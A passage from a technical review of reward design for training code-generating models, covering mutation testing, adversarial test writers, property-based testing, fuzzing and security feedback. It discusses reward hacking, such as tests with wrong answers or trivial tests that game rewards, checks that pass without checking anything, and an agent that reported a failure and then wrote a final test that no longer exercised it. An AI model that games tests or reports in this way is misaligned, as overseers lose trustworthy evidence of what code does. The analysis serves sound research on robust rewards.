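The complete `split` shows why. Adding a test with `k = 0` to the original three gives full coverage and the maximum reward, but the mutant that drops the leftover cents survives. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have a limited ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, and suggest adding mutation to the method.

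### Learning from a coding model's mistakes

Artificial faults may be unnecessary if a coding model's own mistakes can be used instead. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) presents UTRL, a method that alternates between training a test writer and training a coder. The coder writes several programs for a problem, and the test writer receives a discrimination reward equal to the share of those programs that fail at least one valid test. If four of six programs fail, the reward is 0.67. The coder then trains to pass the tests, which leaves subtler mistakes for the test writer to find.

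The two models, both versions of Qwen3-4B, drove each other to improve at first. The coder's first round of training made its programs harder to fault, which lowered the discrimination reward from 0.63 to 0.38. Training the test writer further raised the reward to 0.45. A third round made no notable difference.

Lee and colleagues evaluated the tests by using them to choose the best of 32 programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for each of 945 contest problems. The chosen program was correct on 14.9% of problems with the trained model's tests, compared with 9.8% with tests by the untrained Qwen3-4B and 13.3% with tests by GPT-4.1. It was correct on 20.3% with the benchmark's own tests, so the generated tests still missed many wrong programs.

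*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, CURE, which trains a single model to write both programs and tests. CURE runs each generated test on 16 programs that existing tests have already sorted into correct and incorrect. If the generated test accepts every correct program, it earns a point for each incorrect program it rejects. Otherwise, it loses a point for each incorrect program it accepts.

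Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct and 10 are wrong. A test that accepts all 6 correct programs and rejects 7 of the wrong ones earns 7 points. A test that accepts all 16 programs or rejects all 16 earns no points. A test that rejects one correct program and accepts four wrong ones loses 4 points.

Training with CURE raised models' share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points. However, when Lee and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with UTRL, using its tests to choose code solved 14.1% of problems, compared with 9.7% for CURE. They attribute part of the difference to UTRL training the model to write a good set of tests, while CURE rewards each test separately.

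### Two models with opposite goals

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the test writer read the program it is trying to break. This would be risky if one model wrote both the programs and the tests, because it could write easy tests for its own programs and collect the reward for passing them. Code-A1 avoids this by using two separate models. The coder gets more reward when its programs pass, and the test writer gets more when they fail.

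The system also keeps a "Mistake Book", a record of the tests that the coder has failed on each problem. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the share of these old tests that a program passes, and $P_{\text{new}}$ the share of new tests it passes. The rewards for the coder and the test writer are

$$R_{\text{coder}} = \frac{P_{\text{old}} + P_{\text{new}}}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{tester}} = \frac{V}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1}{2}$$

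Here $V$ is the share of new tests that are valid. If a program passes 80% of the old tests and 50% of the new ones, and 90% of the new tests are valid, the coder gets a reward of 0.65 and the test writer gets about 0.78. The test writer gets more reward for finding failures that the old tests didn't cover, and the coder loses reward if it reintroduces an old mistake.

In one problem, the coder had to write a program that finds every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without duplicates. An early version sometimes returned the same set twice, yet it passed the existing tests and those the test writer produced before training. After training, the test writer exposed the fault by trying lists with many repeated values, such as `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`, a rare case that ordinary tests tend to miss.

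Wang and colleagues measured test quality by multiplying the share of valid tests by the mutation score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this product rose from 14.7 to 19.7 out of 100, mostly because more of the tests were valid. When the model wrote five tests per problem, the share of valid tests rose from 28.7% to 37.2%, while the mutation score rose only from 51.3% to 53.1%. A single model that wrote both programs and tests did nearly as well, at 19.5.

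### How a test writer can cheat

A model rewarded for making programs fail can easily earn that reward by writing tests with wrong expected answers. A test that expects `split(10, 3)` to return 5, 5 and 0 would fail on every mutant and count as killing them all, but it would also fail on every correct program. Using such tests to reward a coder would penalize correct code.

Each method therefore checks the tests against something it trusts:

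| Method | What earns credit | Treatment of invalid tests |
|---|---|---|
| MIST-RL | Killing new mutants | A penalty if the test fails on a correct solution |
| CVeDRL | Reaching more branches | A penalty if the test crashes or fails on a correct solution |
| UTRL | Exposing the coder's wrong programs | No credit for exposing programs, and a lower validity score |
| CURE | Accepting right programs and rejecting wrong ones | No credit if the test rejects a program that passed the existing tests |
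| Code-A1 | Making the coder's programs fail | A correct solution supplies the right answer, or the system discards the test |

The size of the penalty also matters, but MIST-RL's paper gives it as 1 in one place and 10 in another, which makes the method harder to reproduce. Even with the penalty, about a quarter of the trained model's output on HumanEval failed on the correct solution.

The opposite shortcut is to write tests that are valid but trivial. When Wang and colleagues rewarded CURE's tests only for accepting every correct program, wrong programs passed the model's correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. In Code-A1, rewarding only validity also led to trivial tests, while rewarding only failures made training unstable. UTRL also guards against suites with a single easy test. If a suite has fewer tests than a required minimum, UTRL divides the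 number of valid tests by that minimum. If the minimum were 10, a suite with one valid test would earn a validity score of 0.1 instead of 1.

*ATGen* (2025), a related system, balances the two goals by weighting correct answers, exposed faults and proper format equally. It also relies on known solutions to check the answers. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out that UTRL still depends on reference programs during training and CURE on existing tests. For tasks made from real changes to a repository, the programmers' own fix could serve as the reference solution.

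Tests based on a correct solution can still fail correct programs. A test that takes its expected answer from the complete `split`, for example, would reject the equally valid 3, 3, 4. The same problem arises if a test uses an input that the task doesn't allow, because the reference solution will often return something anyway, and a correct program that returns something else will fail. A test writer rewarded for failures has an incentive to look for such inputs, and checking its tests against the reference solution would not prevent this. Requiring several different correct programs to agree, as Chambon and colleagues did, would catch some of these tests.

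### What happened to the code

UTRL and Code-A1 both used generated tests to train a coder, so their results can show whether better tests led to better programs. In UTRL, the coder trained on its generated tests solved 15.3% of unseen contest problems, compared with 15.9% for a copy trained on the existing tests. A copy trained on tests by GPT-4o solved fewer than 12%. UTRL's tests were therefore nearly as effective for training as the existing ones, which is useful for problems that have solutions but no tests. The existing tests were not an especially high standard, though, because they came from TACO, where Ye and colleagues found many thin test suites.

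CURE's main experiment rewarded the coder based on existing tests, so the coder's average gain of 5.3 points is weak evidence about the value of generated tests. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 150 steps using tests written by their 4-billion-parameter model. The gains were comparable to those from the existing tests.

Code-A1 did slightly better than existing tests. The scores below are averages over the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP and a third benchmark, BigCodeBench:

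| Size of coder | Before training | Existing tests | One model for both jobs | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

The advantage over existing tests was between 0.35 and 1.01 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Wang and colleagues call the existing tests human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, the synthetic collection whose weak tests Ye and colleagues had to replace, so the comparison doesn't show that Code-A1 beats careful tests written by people. The paper also reports better results than CURE at smaller sizes, but the two started from different base models.

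Other experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter coder show where the gain came from. When the test writer could not read the coder's programs, the average fell to 55.0%, below the result with existing tests. Without the Mistake Book, it fell to 55.8%. But the test writer may not need to keep adapting to the coder. A new coder trained on a fixed set of tests from the trained test writer scored 56.8%, almost the same as with the full method. Even tests from the untrained test writer gave 55.4%.

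These scores are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether the extra correct programs handle more rare cases or just more ordinary ones. Of the five methods, only MIST-RL uses mutants in its reward, and it only chooses code rather than training a coder, so the effect of a mutation reward on a trained coder remains untested here. Code-A1's tests are also narrow, because each must call one function and compare its result with a stored answer. This excludes programs that read files or change state over several steps, as well as checks of a general rule such as "the shares sum to the total".

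## Property-based testing and fuzzing as training signals

Property-based testing and fuzzing both generate their own inputs, so either could provide feedback on rare cases that nobody thought to test. How useful that feedback is depends on which inputs they generate and what counts as a failure.

### Testing `split` with rules

A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express this as

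$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the program, $\mathrm{pre}(x)$ means that the input is valid, and $P$ is the rule that relates the input to the output. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so a generator draws a sample and an oracle checks the rule on each one. Here is a test of `split`, written with the Python library Hypothesis:

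```python
@given(st.integers(0, 1000), st.integers(1, 10))
def test_sum(total, k):
    assert sum(split(total, k)) == total
```

The first line is the generator, which draws a total from 0 to 1,000 and a `k` from 1 to 10. The last line is the oracle. The incomplete `split` breaks the rule at (10, 3), where its shares sum to 9. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If all inputs were equally likely, about 71% would leave a remainder, so the test would almost certainly fail within a few tries.

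Suppose the first failure is (437, 6), where the shares sum to 432. Hypothesis then shrinks the input, trying simpler values and keeping those that still fail. It might end at (1, 2), where two people share one cent and each gets nothing. The mistake is easier to see in this smaller example.

The sum rule accepts both 4, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 4, so it doesn't reject correct code for choosing a different order. But a correct rule can still be too weak to catch incorrect code. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that drops some elements but still passes a test that its output is in order. Similarly, a version of `split` that gives all the money to the first person satisfies the sum rule. Requiring the shares to differ by at most one cent rejects that version, but not a function that ignores `k` and returns the whole total as a single share. Requiring exactly `k` shares rejects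 that function. For valid inputs, the three rules together allow only the correct shares, in any order.

None of these rules covers the missing error check, because the generator never draws a `k` below 1. Covering it takes a separate test that draws only values below 1 and checks that each one produces an error.

### Fuzzing `split`

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few saved inputs and repeats the same steps until its time runs out:

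1. It picks a saved input and alters it, for example by changing a number.
2. It runs the program on the altered input and records which code the program executes.
3. It reports the input if the program crashes.
4. It saves the input if the program executed code that no earlier input had reached.

If the fuzzer starts with (10, 1) and changes the 1 to a 0, the incomplete `split` divides by zero and crashes. In the complete version, the same input reaches the line that raises the error. No earlier input ran that line, so the fuzzer saves this one and alters it further. In a long program, this lets the fuzzer get past several conditions to a rare branch. The incomplete `split` has only one line, so coverage gives the fuzzer no guidance and it finds the zero by luck.

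The complete version also raises an exception when `k` is 0, as its specification requires. A fuzzer that counts every exception as a crash would report this correct code as faulty but pass a version that returns an empty list instead. Using that fuzzer's results as a reward would favour code that hides errors.

Four wrong versions of `split` show what each check misses. The first three don't validate `k`, and the three rules about shares use only values of `k` that are 1 or more.

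| Check | Drops the leftover cents | Gives everything to the first person | Returns the total as one share | Correct, but returns an empty list if `k` is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't crash | Caught at `k = 0` | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The shares sum to the total | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The shares differ by at most one cent | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
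| There are `k` shares | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| A `k` below 1 raises an error | Caught at `k = -2` | Caught | Caught | Caught |

### Feedback while a model writes code

The Property-Generated Solver, first published in June 2025, helps a model repair its own program by showing it a property the program violates. In the revised paper, *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the program and another writes 64 inputs and code to check five properties. The system discards any property that fails on the task's public examples. It then runs the program on the inputs and picks the shortest one that leads to a violation. The first model receives that input, the wrong output and the violated property, and revises the program, for up to five rounds.

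Models repaired more programs when the feedback presented a failure as a broken rule than when it gave the expected and actual outputs. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, 28.1% of programs were correct before any repair. One repair attempt raised this to 36.2% with the broken rule and 32.0% with the outputs. Short failing inputs also helped more than long ones. On the easy problems, the shortest raised the average score of three models by 13.2 points and the longest by 9.1.

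The full method raised the LiveCodeBench score of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 64.4% to 76.5%. The best competing repair method tested reached 73.6%.

This can work partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. On 100 problems, the model was 63% accurate at writing programs and 87% accurate at verifying them, rising to 93% after the system filtered the properties. Inserting the properties into the programs as checks cut the share that silently gave a wrong answer from 25.3% to 12.6%, so the checks still missed about half of these wrong programs.

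The filter also can't catch a rule that is wrong only in rare cases that the public examples leave out. For example, a model might propose the rule that all shares from `split` are equal. The filter would keep this rule because the totals in the three original tests divide evenly. The rule would then reject the complete `split` at (10, 3) and accept the version that loses a cent.

Security faults are often rare cases too, since they may appear only when an attacker chooses the input. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, in which a model writes short attack scripts without predicting the correct output. The system runs the scripts, looks for memory errors, applies 21 fixed rules about forbidden effects, and asks a language model about the unclear cases. Each fixed rule works much like a property, because it applies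 whatever the correct output is.

In the main comparison, GPT-5.4-mini repaired its own programs over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. The researchers then scored the programs with hidden tests of function and security.

| Feedback | Change in the share it rated secure, in points | Change in the share that passed the hidden tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
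| A static analyser, which inspects code without running it | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A language model that reads the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary test generation. The model passed more and more of the generated tests, but its programs got slightly worse. FALCON probably benefited from not needing to predict an output, although it also had better checks.

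The gains were smaller when agents edited whole repositories. On 186 tasks, FALCON raised the share of patches that met the security standard by 3.2 to 5.0 points, depending on the model, and no model exceeded 26%.

### Finding rare faults in finished programs

If generated inputs reach rare cases better than hand-picked ones, property-based tests should catch faults that example-based tests miss. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 HumanEval problems where the extended tests from EvalPlus had shown that the benchmark's own solutions fail on unusual inputs. Each kind of test caught 11 of the 16 faults, and together they caught 13.

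Neither was better, since each caught a fault that the other missed. One fault made a Fibonacci function too slow for large inputs. The generator exposed it by going up to 100, while the examples stopped at 35. The property in that test was only that the result is never negative, so it was the larger inputs, not the property, that exposed the fault. In another problem, a function gave the wrong answer for zero and negative numbers. The examples included some of these inputs, but every generator started at 1 and so missed the fault.

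This study is small and includes only faults that an existing set of examples had already caught. The researchers also had to remove 7 of 146 property-based tests and 48 of 468 example tests by hand because those tests were wrong.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) tried the technique on a much larger scale in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties, writes tests with Hypothesis, and decides whether each failure is a real fault. It produced 984 bug reports across 100 Python packages. Researchers examined 50 of them and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% both valid and worth reporting.

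One valid report showed that rounding errors sometimes made a random-number function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, return negative numbers, which it should never do. In other reports, the agent had misread what the developers wanted. For instance, it tested that a function for calculating Easter always returns a Sunday. The function doesn't for some years in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intentional.

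The paper's estimate of $9.93 per valid bug is probably too low. It applies a 56% validity rate to all reports, but the researchers measured that rate on a sample drawn only from the 80% that a model had rated highest.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including databases, compilers and PyTorch, and filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the other 68 await a decision. Of the confirmed reports, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. The new bugs came from all ten programs, and some involved rare inputs. For example, a function that replaces text in the database ArangoDB returned nothing, with a warning, instead of an empty string, but only when the original text was empty.

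Only 24 of the 180 reports were about crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were about wrong results, which a fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed. But fuzzers built for one type of program were better at finding crashes. One of them, MetaMut, found 23 crashes in two compilers, while the agent found 4, none of which MetaMut found.

*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that fuzzing and unit tests each catch faults the other misses in code written by a language model. Its fuzzer, which checks for crashes, timeouts, number overflows and inconsistent results, caught 226 of 336 faulty solutions to programming puzzles. Generated unit tests caught 163, and the two methods together caught 267 (79.5%). But half of the prompts deliberately asked for faults that the fuzzer checks for, such as slow algorithms or number overflows, so it may do less well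 on the mistakes a model makes by itself.

### Training on the results

Masud and colleagues describe several uses of fuzzing in reinforcement learning, but in these the model being trained is the fuzzer, so it learns to find faults in existing programs rather than to avoid them when writing code. CovRL-Fuzz, for example, trains a language model to alter test programs for JavaScript interpreters, with more reward for reaching rarely executed code and a penalty for invalid programs. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), another survey, reports that CovRL-Fuzz found 58 security bugs, 50 of them previously unknown.

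Le and colleagues did train models to write code, using GRPO on two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Half of a program's reward was the share of unit tests it passed. The other half came from a security signal, which differed between the six experimental groups. With FALCON, the security half was 0 if an attack script triggered a violation and 1 otherwise. The researchers trained each group with three random seeds and scored it on 164 new tasks. The results below give the share of programs that passed both the functional and the security tests:

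| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned scorer | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned scorer | 52.0% | 77.3% |

FALCON beat both alternatives by more than 10 points at each model size. With the smaller model, the rewards from the static analyser and the learned scorer kept rising late in training while performance on new tasks fell. Rewards based on running the code therefore seem harder to raise without real improvement.

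The comparison has no group trained on unit tests alone, so it ranks the security signals but doesn't measure how much FALCON adds to an ordinary test reward. To save time, the researchers had a model write a fixed set of attack scripts for each task before training and reused them throughout, which isn't fuzzing in the usual sense. The models could have adapted to those particular attacks, although the results on new tasks suggest they learned more than that.

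*ATGen* also used a trained test writer to reward a coding model. Its training curves show that the model earned higher rewards with ATGen's tests than with tests from an older system, UTGen. This is weak evidence of better code, because the two sets of tests differ and easier tests would also raise rewards. ATGen's tests compare results with stored answers rather than general rules.

No published experiment appears to have trained a coding model to satisfy general properties on randomly generated inputs, or to withstand a coverage-guided fuzzer. It is therefore unknown whether rewarding a model this way would make it handle more rare cases. Research on repair and fault-finding shows what could go wrong.

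### False alarms and empty passes

When a person looks for bugs, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of reading. During training, nobody reads the failures, so a wrong property would lower the reward for correct code every time its task came up. The low rejection rate in Naziri and colleagues' study is therefore a misleading guide for training, because they read each report before filing it. Only 9 of the 30 failures they sampled at random from the agent's tests were real faults.

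Developers who have a correct solution to a task can remove many bad properties by testing them against it. For example, testing against the complete `split` would show that the rule that all shares are equal is wrong. The methods for training test writers use the same check, but it can still miss a property that rejects a different correct solution.

A generator that draws invalid inputs penalizes programs for failing on cases they don't have to handle, while one that is too narrow misses the rare cases the reward is meant to cover. The agent's prompt favors missing some valid inputs over drawing invalid ones, which makes sense for bug reports. But in one PyTorch session, the agent found and reported a failure, then wrote a final test that no longer generated the inputs that caused it. Using that test as a reward would have given the faulty code full marks.

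A test can also pass without having checked anything. When a program is translated from C to Rust, the original can act as the oracle for differential fuzzing, in which a fuzzer runs both versions on the same inputs and reports any difference. The system in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) sends mistakes back to the model for repair and counts a translation as successful if the fuzzer finds no difference within its time limit. A fuzzer that rarely reaches the unusual branches will therefore accept many faulty translations. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) addresses this by having an agent keep adapting the fuzzer to the program, which made the search for differences more efficient.

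*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) examined eleven translation systems and found that their own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. One system, VERT, had recorded 90 passes from a verification tool, but the tool did not reach the statement it was supposed to check in any of them. Checks can also fail to approve correct translations. In *RustAssure* (2025), a fuzzer approved only 10 of 31 translated functions because the fuzzer itself kept crashing, while another method established that 25 of the 31 were equivalent to the originals.

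A reward therefore needs a rule for runs that produce no evidence. Le and colleagues penalized a program only if one of the fixed checks detected a violation, and treated unclear results as secure. They feared that repeatedly penalizing correct code would make the model write over-defensive programs that work less well. In a separate evaluation, the fixed checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe runs. But under this rule, a program gets full security reward when no script successfully tests it.

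### Running time and chance

Each round of training in Le and colleagues' study produced 512 programs, eight for each of 64 tasks. The property-based tests in Tanaka and colleagues' study took about 2.5 seconds per problem. At that speed, testing 512 programs would take about 22 minutes on one processor. Yang and colleagues' fuzzer spent about 25 seconds on each program, so testing all 512 would take three and a half hours. Developers can spread this work over many processors, but they have to pay for it in every round of training.

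Writing a task's properties is a one-off cost, because every attempt at the task can reuse them. Naziri and colleagues spent about $2.20 per program feature with Claude Opus 5, or about four cents with the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash, whose tests covered less of the code. At those rates, 10,000 training tasks would cost roughly $22,000 or $430.

There are ways to save running time, but they can let faulty code through. Yang and colleagues fuzz only the programs they predict are likely to be faulty. This cut total fuzzing time from 337 minutes to 141, but 33 of the 231 programs they skipped were faulty and would have received full reward in training. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward based on static checks, which don't run the code, cut training time by up to half for some models and improved three of the four models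 tested. But static checks could accept the `split` that loses a cent.

Reusing a fixed set of inputs takes less work than generating new ones, but a model may learn to handle only those inputs. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) notes that developers can't fit a program to inputs that don't exist until the test runs. However, new inputs make the reward depend partly on luck. Suppose a program fails on 1% of inputs, so it has about a 37% chance of passing 100 random ones. If a group contains eight copies of this program, each tested on its own random inputs, their rewards will differ 97% of the time. GRPO would then reinforce some copies and discourage others, even though they are identical. These errors cancel out on average, but they add noise to training.

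Giving every attempt in a group the same random inputs would solve this. Identical programs would then always earn the same reward, and developers could still draw new inputs for the next round. This is harder with coverage-guided fuzzing, because the fuzzer's inputs depend on the code being tested. Developers could pool the inputs the fuzzer saves for each attempt in the group and run every attempt on the whole pool.

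Repeating the whole process can also change the result. Naziri and colleagues ran the same tests four times with different random seeds. With Opus 5, the amount of code the tests reached varied by less than 2% for eight of the ten programs, but by about 10% for the database PostgreSQL. The researchers didn't measure how much the properties would change if the agent wrote them again, because that would have cost too much.

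### Credit for part of the specification

A reward that requires every rule to hold on every input gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails. An experiment with formal verification shows how much this can matter. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its stated properties on all valid inputs, and it divides the proof into separate claims.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares two rewards based on a verifier's results. One gave a program a point only if the whole proof succeeded. The other also gave credit for each claim the verifier could prove. On new code-generation tasks, the model trained with partial credit succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the model trained with the pass-or-fail reward. The difference was much smaller when the task was to repair the annotations that help the verifier, at 76.7% versus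 75.2%. Partial credit probably matters most when complete successes are rare at the start of training.

The obvious way to give partial credit with random inputs is to reward a program for the share it handles correctly, but this gives almost no credit for rare cases. Suppose two of eight attempts work on every input, two fail on 1% of inputs, and four fail on half. GRPO gives the complete programs an advantage of 1.02 and the nearly complete ones 0.98, so it reinforces both about equally. Under a pass-or-fail reward that detects the rare failure, the advantages would be 1.73 for the complete programs and −0.58 for all the others. This separates complete programs from nearly complete ones, but gives the nearly complete ones the same advantage as those that fail half the time.

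The problem with counting satisfied properties is that a useless program can score as high as a mostly correct one. On valid inputs, the `split` that loses leftover cents satisfies two of the three rules about shares, and so does the useless version that returns the whole total as one share. Le and colleagues' reward has a similar flaw. A program that does nothing fails every unit test but triggers no security violation, so it can earn 0.5, the same as a program that passes every unit test but has a security hole.

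Masud and colleagues advise against sums that let an additional score make up for failed tests. They suggest giving the additional score only to programs that have already passed. If that score were given for satisfying general properties, then among the programs that pass the ordinary tests, those that also handle the rare case would earn more. A reward based only on the ordinary tests would be the same for all of them.

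## Does the training carry over to real faults?

Better rewards matter to the people who use software only if the trained model also copes with faults it never met in training. Most of the training experiments scored their models on short functions or contest problems. A gain of two points there could mean fewer failures in real software, or no change at all. The evidence can be ranked by how close it comes to real use:

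1. The model does better on new tasks, scored with the kind of test it trained on.
2. It does better on new tasks when more thorough tests do the scoring.
3. It does better at other kinds of programming work, such as writing tests or building a library.
4. It deals better with bugs that arose in real projects, as opposed to faults that researchers planted.
5. The software it writes fails less often once people use it.

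The order is rough, because a study can use real bugs and still score the repairs with tests that cover few cases. Step 4 also covers two abilities, repairing a reported bug and avoiding writing such a bug in the first place. The second ability matters more for neglected rare cases, because a bug report already describes the case that the original programmer missed.

| Step | Training results that reach it | Change with better tests |
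|---|---|---|
| 1. New tasks, similar tests | *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang and colleagues, Chambon and colleagues | −2.0 to +3.2 points |
| 2. New tasks, more thorough tests | Ye and colleagues, Code-A1 | Gains of less than 2 points |
| 3. Other kinds of programming work | None | Unknown |
| 4. Bugs from real projects | *The Verification Horizon*, which also changed the tasks | Better on two of three benchmarks |
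| 5. Failures in use | None | Unknown |

The table leaves out *AceReason-Nemotron* because it gives no figures for its comparison, and MIST-RL and the Property-Generated Solver because neither involved training a coding model.

### Stronger tests for repository tasks

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared weak and strong test suites on whole repositories. They began with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the programmers' fix. An AI agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches. On 5,351 of the tasks, about 30%, a wrong patch still earned full reward.

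The researchers strengthened the tests for these tasks. The programmers' fix still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the issue or from behaviour that was already public. The researchers managed this for 4,909 tasks and used 4,889 of them in the comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on those tasks with the original tests and another with the stronger tests.

On 483 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the copy trained with stronger tests led at every point where the researchers compared the two. It solved 59.1% after 200 steps, while the copy trained with the original tests reached at most 55.5% in 350 steps. The programmers wrote both the scoring tests and the original training tests, so any advantage from familiar tests would have gone to the lower-scoring copy.

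This lead is much larger than the 0.2 points on MBPP. One likely reason is that every task in this comparison had a known gap in its tests, while most MBPP tasks had no gap that the check before training could find. The model was also larger and the tasks harder. But most of the paper's comparisons, probably including this one, rest on a single training run per copy. Successive scores from one run are not independent, so leading every time is weaker evidence than it seems.

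During training, the system stopped using a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. After 250 steps, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the stronger ones. A developer who compared the models only by this figure would have picked the one trained on the original tests, which was the worse model.

The result reaches step 4 for repairing bugs. It doesn't show whether the additional repairs were complete, because the audits found that SWE-bench Verified's tests accept many patches that miss cases.

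### Tests that help and tests that harm

An agent that overlooks a rare case while writing a patch will probably overlook it again while writing the test. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the two jobs to separate agents. The test agent reads the issue and the buggy code, then writes a test that must fail on that code. The system then freezes the test. If the repair agent's first patch fails, the agent sees the test output and can revise the patch up to five times. The system submits the first patch that passes.

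In one Django issue, the code had to reject an argument called `real_apps` if it had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only when the argument was non-empty, so an empty list got through. The test agent had tried an empty list and expected an error. After seeing the failure, the repair agent made the check run whenever the caller supplied the argument.

Both agents started from the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The test agent first imitated 5,000 runs by a stronger model and then trained with GRPO. Its reward depended partly on how well a test sorted up to eight patches already known to be correct or wrong:

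$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct patches accepted}}{\text{correct patches}} + \frac{\text{wrong patches rejected}}{\text{wrong patches}}\right)$$

A valid test earned nothing unless it failed on the buggy code and passed on the programmers' fix. A test that met both conditions earned 0.2, or 0.5 if its balanced accuracy reached 0.8, or 1 if its score was perfect. For example, if there are five correct patches and three wrong ones, a test that accepts all five correct patches and rejects two of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.83 and earns 0.5. To earn 1, it must also reject the third wrong patch, which may be the one that misses a rare case.

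The repair agent trained with a test from the original project as its feedback. It earned 1.5 for solving the issue at the first attempt and 1 for solving it after a revision. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
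| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| One of the benchmark's own tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The two trained agents together solved 72.6% of the issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent solved without a test. Training the repair agent raised the rate by 7.1 points without any generated tests, and adding tests from the other trained agent raised it by another 4.3. The full system also used more compute per issue than the untrained agent, and the study has no baseline that used the same amount.

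Tests from the untrained agent lowered the score by 3.9 points, which prompted news reports in September 2026 that AI-written tests can make coding agents worse. Only 22.2% of that agent's attempts produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the programmers' fix. The harm must come mainly from tests that rejected correct patches and led the repair agent to break them. When a weak test passes the first patch, the system submits that patch unchanged, as it would have without a test.

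Training raised the share of sound tests to 62.2%, and the tests then helped. For these agents, generated tests stop doing harm somewhere between the share before training and 62.2%. Wrong tests also did some harm when used for training. In the full system, a repair agent trained on generated tests solved 70.9% of issues, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the projects' tests.

Sound tests can still cover too little. GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score by 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 0.7 on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where a single test from the benchmark raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller because fixes in SWE-bench Pro must meet more requirements. The median task there has three tests of new behaviour, against one in SWE-bench Verified, while each generated set of tests concentrates on a single behaviour.

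Simply asking an agent for more tests seems to achieve little. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write new test files and two others not to. The number of issues each model solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues with either prompt, but 27 of those it solved with one prompt went unsolved with the other.

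Most of the checks in five models' test files required one exact value. Only 3.5% to 9.2% tested for a range, an approximate value or an expected error, so the tests can rarely have confirmed that the code fails when it should.

### From fixing issues to other programming work

An agent that learned to be thorough while fixing bugs should also be more thorough when it writes tests or builds a program from nothing. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, compared agents trained on three collections of issue-fixing tasks: SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. They also trained their own agent on a mixture of work. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used SWT-Bench, where the agent writes a test that reproduces an issue, and Commit-0, where it builds a library from scratch. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter versions:

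| Training | Fixing issues | Reproducing issues | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
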